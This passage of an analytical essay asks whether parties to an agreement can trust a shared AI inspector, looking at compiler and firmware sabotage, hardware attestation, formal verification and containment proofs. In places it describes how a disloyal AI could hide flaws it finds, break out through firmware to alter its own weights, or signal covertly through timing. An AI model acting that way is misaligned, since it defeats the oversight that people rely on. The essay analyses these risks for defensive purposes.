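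This undermines one of A and B's safeguards. They planned to agree on a reference value by compiling the inspector's code separately and comparing the results. If both use the same sabotaged compiler, they will get the same measurement and approve a program that does not match the source code they reviewed.

Firmware can hide sabotage in a similar way. If B requests a hash of a chip's firmware and the firmware itself computes it, sabotaged firmware can return the hash of the approved version. Baker and colleagues compare this with Thompson's compiler. Measured boot prevents the simplest form of this, but nothing measures the read-only code that takes the first measurement. They suggest checking that code by taking chips apart and scanning the memory that holds it.

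### Checking the tools with other tools

The best-developed reply to Thompson is diverse double-compiling, which Wheeler (2009) described and proved correct under stated assumptions in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method tests a suspect compiler using a second, unrelated one. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler should be able to reproduce itself from its own source code, the test works as follows.

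1. The second compiler translates the suspect's source code. The result is an intermediate compiler. Its machine code differs from the suspect's, because different compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source code describes.
2. The intermediate compiler translates the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The two files should be identical if the suspect compiler matches its source code, since both were built from that source by compilers that behave the same way. They will differ if the suspect contains something that its source code does not. The suspect never runs during these steps, so it cannot interfere.

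Wheeler first tried this on tcc, a small C compiler, and the files did not match because of two ordinary bugs. One was in how tcc converted certain numbers, and the other left two bytes of memory unset. Once Wheeler worked around them, the files were identical. The method later worked on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and detected deliberate sabotage in a small compiler.

The method assumes that the second compiler does not contain the same sabotage as the first, though the second can be slow or even sabotaged in some other way. This favours the defender, because an attacker has to corrupt every compiler the defender might choose, and the defender can write a new one in secret. Wheeler describes a pass as "more like a legal" proof than a mathematical one, and tests with other compilers can strengthen it. A pass establishes only that the machine code matches the source code, so someone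 still has to check the source code for anything malicious.

A and B could clear the inspector's ordinary software this way, but not its weights, because retraining a model does not reproduce them exactly.

Chips are also harder to check than compilers. Wheeler points out that the method needs a way to tell whether two chips are equal, but real chips differ in small, harmless defects. Factories also alter layouts, and their contracts may forbid even the chip's designers from seeing the changes. Baker and colleagues mention rerunning the software that turns a written design into a layout, but that software can use up to 100,000 processor cores for one design, and its output may vary between runs.

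Another option is to run the same calculation on chips from different suppliers and compare the answers. This assumes that the suppliers' back doors do not act together. If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of being compromised and the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 1%. But if half of each supplier's risk comes from design software that both use, that chance is at least 5%.

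Physical inspection also assumes that the microscope's own software shows a true image. All of these methods require B to start by trusting something, but they make deception harder because it succeeds only if several unrelated things go wrong together.

### Moved trust and circular trust

Gloria Z objects that attestation only shifts trust to the hardware's vendors. Inspection has the same problem, Gloria Z argues, because if the vendors let an auditor into their factories, everyone else has to trust the auditor. B started with one AI system it could not trust, and must now trust chip makers, the holders of their signing keys, compiler developers, and the auditors who examine all of these.

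The objection is right about the length of the list, but moving trust is not circular reasoning. An argument is circular if a person can accept one of its premises only by already accepting its conclusion, as in "The inspector is loyal, because the inspector says so." The argument "The chip loaded the tested weights, because the maker kept its signing key secret" is not circular, because the maker can keep its key secret whether or not the inspector is loyal, and B can investigate the maker without asking the inspector.

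A buyer who doubts that a ring is solid gold can weigh it and measure its volume. The scales may be faulty, so the buyer has moved some trust from the jeweller to the maker of the scales. But the accuracy of the scales does not depend on what the ring is made of, and the buyer can test them on a known weight. Similarly, B's premises about hardware may be false, but their truth does not depend on the inspector's values.

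The reply works only if the chip's makers and auditors are independent of both the inspector and A. They may depend on A if the chip's maker obeys A's government.

### When the hardware depends on the AI

The independence from the inspector's values could also disappear if AI systems design or check the chips. Baker and colleagues expect AI to help with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. This work is labour-intensive, and AI could make it cheaper and extend it to more complex chips. Gloria Z expects that AI's skill at finding security flaws will raise the standard hardware must meet and speed up repairs.

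Suppose B asks an AI system running the same model as the inspector to search the chip's firmware for back doors. A disloyal model might find one and not report it. B's trust in the chip would then depend partly on assuming that the model is loyal, which is what B was trying to establish. A different model from the same company would be only a little better, because the two might share a flaw from their training.

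How much B must trust the AI depends on what B asks it to produce. If the AI reports a flaw, B's engineers can try to exploit it themselves. If it writes a formal proof, a small program can check every step. But if it reports that it searched and found nothing, B has no similar way to check. B could therefore accept flaws and proofs that pass these checks from any AI system, even an untrustworthy one, but should give little weight to an AI's assurance that a chip has no flaws.

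The inspector might also attack the machine it runs on. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and the models started with extra access. This is evidence that the models are able to carry out such an attack, but not that they would try to.

The hardware records the inspector's launch before the inspector starts running, so the inspector cannot prevent that record. It could still affect later reports if it found a flaw in the firmware, which might let it extract the chip's signing key or change its own weights after the loader had hashed them. B's confidence in a report from June therefore depends partly on the inspector having behaved well since March, or having been unable to break out. B can reduce this dependence by putting some checks on a separate device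 that the inspector cannot reach, and by repeating the inspector's work on B's own machines.

### Hardware that demands a proof

An attestation report identifies a program, but people still have to decide whether the program is safe. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose "provably compliant hardware", which would run only programs that carry a proof of safety. A graphics processor of this kind would not run any code without a valid proof that the code met the processor's specification.

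A toy version of the inspector shows how such a proof works. The specification requires the output to be either 0, for "no violation", or 1, for "send human inspectors". The program computes a score and returns 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The proof covers each of these two branches and shows that its output is allowed. The chip checks both cases and then runs the program. If someone adds a third branch that returns a laboratory's secrets, the proof fails and the chip does not run the program.

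Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work for a real system into four parts: discovering the knowledge and algorithms it needs, specifying what it must do, writing code that meets the specification, and proving that the code does so. AI could do most of this work. Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check, and one existing checker, for a system called MetaMath, is only 300 lines long. An AI system with bad aims could not get a false proof past a correct checker. AI may therefore write the code and the proof but not the checker, and humans control the specification, with AI's help.

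This would extend the independence argument from the system's identity to its behaviour. But it would probably exclude the inspector in its current form, because Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to be too messy to verify. They propose having AI extract what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They acknowledge that a system might not be able to do this for its own knowledge until it has human-level intelligence, which some researchers think would be too late. The hardware would also need sensors and tamper protection that engineers could prove reliable.

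They also argue that only a proof can be enough, because if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. In practice, though, a true property can have a proof too long for anyone to find. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that checking a safety property of a fixed, finite system is possible in principle but takes an infeasible amount of computation in the worst case.

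### What the proof would have to say

Critics have focused on the specification. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so most of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

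The same essay considers a DNA synthesis machine that must never make anything harmful. To prove this, engineers would need to predict what any new virus does to a human body. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter objected that the proposals don't need a guarantee this strong, because a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens would already be useful, and that property can be defined without simulating a body. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified.

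In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a proof of safety needs a model of the world as well as a specification, and that someone has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

In the case of the shared inspector, B wants a proof that the inspector raises the alarm whenever a laboratory breaks the agreement. Suppose the agreement lets AI systems write at most half of the training code for their successors. The two sides could define this limit by the number of lines marked as written by AI, and they could prove that the inspector counts those lines correctly. But if a laboratory had its staff retype the AI's code, the inspector would miss the violation while still meeting its specification.

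*The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the weakness to closed specifications, which are fixed in advance, because a system under pressure to score well can find what they leave out, but it does not conclude that specifications are useless. A and B could revise their definition each time a laboratory found a way around it, but every revision would need a new proof, and B would first have to notice the evasion.

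### Developments since 2023

The most ambitious versions of the idea now face impossibility results. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* proves that no universal procedure for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI systems can at once avoid every mistake, recognise every safe system and finish in a reasonable time.

That result does not rule out Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware, which gives up completeness by refusing any program without a proof, including safe ones. It also does not rule out a proof for one particular inspector. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. But A and B have no reason to expect that anyone can find a proof for a system capable of doing the inspector's job.

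Researchers have made more progress by proving properties of the software around the AI. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the AI as a system that could take any action, and proves that the layer between it and the outside world will block every action that breaks a stated rule. The proof does not depend on the AI's training, ability or aims.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small program for building AI agents, and used the tool Dafny to check the proof. AI systems wrote the specification, the formal model of the program and the proof itself. This creates a new risk, because an AI that sees the code can write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, which makes the proof trivial. To address this, they restricted what the AI could see when it derived the safety rules and added tests to reject empty specifications.

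With this method, A could have a proof that the inspector's software will pass on only the two approved messages, but B could not have a proof that the inspector picks the right one, because Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from the method's scope. The proof also assumes that every effect on the outside world goes through the verified layer. An inspector could signal to someone by delaying its answers without breaking any rule, unless the rules covered timing. The proof does not cover bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so A would still need attestation to show that the verified layer is running, along with all the premises that attestation requires.

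### The chance that the enforcer is sound

B can combine its doubts about the hardware with its doubts about the AI in one calculation. Call the enforcer sound if the machine is running the declared model and that model is aligned. Then:

P(sound) = P(declared model is running) × P(aligned, given that model)

In an invented example, B thinks there is a 0.70 chance, without attestation, that A is running the declared model and, after months of joint tests, a 0.60 chance that this model is aligned. The chance of a sound enforcer is then 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Good attestation raises the first number to 0.97 and the product to 0.58. Even perfect hardware could not raise the product above 0.60, the chance that the declared model is aligned.

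The calculation counts any substituted model as unsound, which is reasonable because A would hardly risk a secret substitution to install a model that would follow the agreement just as well. The assumption also has little effect here, since the two results would be 0.45 and 0.585 if one substitute in ten were aligned.

The benefit of attestation grows as the evidence of alignment improves:

| Chance that the declared model is aligned | Sound enforcer without attestation | Sound enforcer with attestation | Gain |
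|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

With B's starting numbers, raising the chance of alignment to 0.90 gives 0.63 without any attestation, which is a bigger improvement than perfect hardware would bring. Attestation can help with alignment only indirectly, by making sure that test results from different months all concern the same model.

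The figure of 0.97 is also hard to reach. A valid report supports the conclusion that the tested inspector is still running only if all ten premises listed earlier are true. If the premises were independent, each would need a 99.7% chance of being true for all ten to hold with 97% probability. If each had a 95% chance, the probability would fall to 60%. The chance that the declared model is running is at least as high as the chance that all ten premises hold, because A might not cheat even if a false premise made it possible.

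The same evidence can also lower both factors. Suppose the AI that reviewed the chip belongs to the same family of models as the inspector, and a new experiment shows that models in this family hide flaws. B might cut its estimate of alignment from 0.60 to 0.30. It would also have to discount the chip review, which might lower the other factor from 0.97 to 0.80. The chance of a sound enforcer would then be 0.24, compared with 0.29 if people or an unrelated AI system had reviewed the chip.
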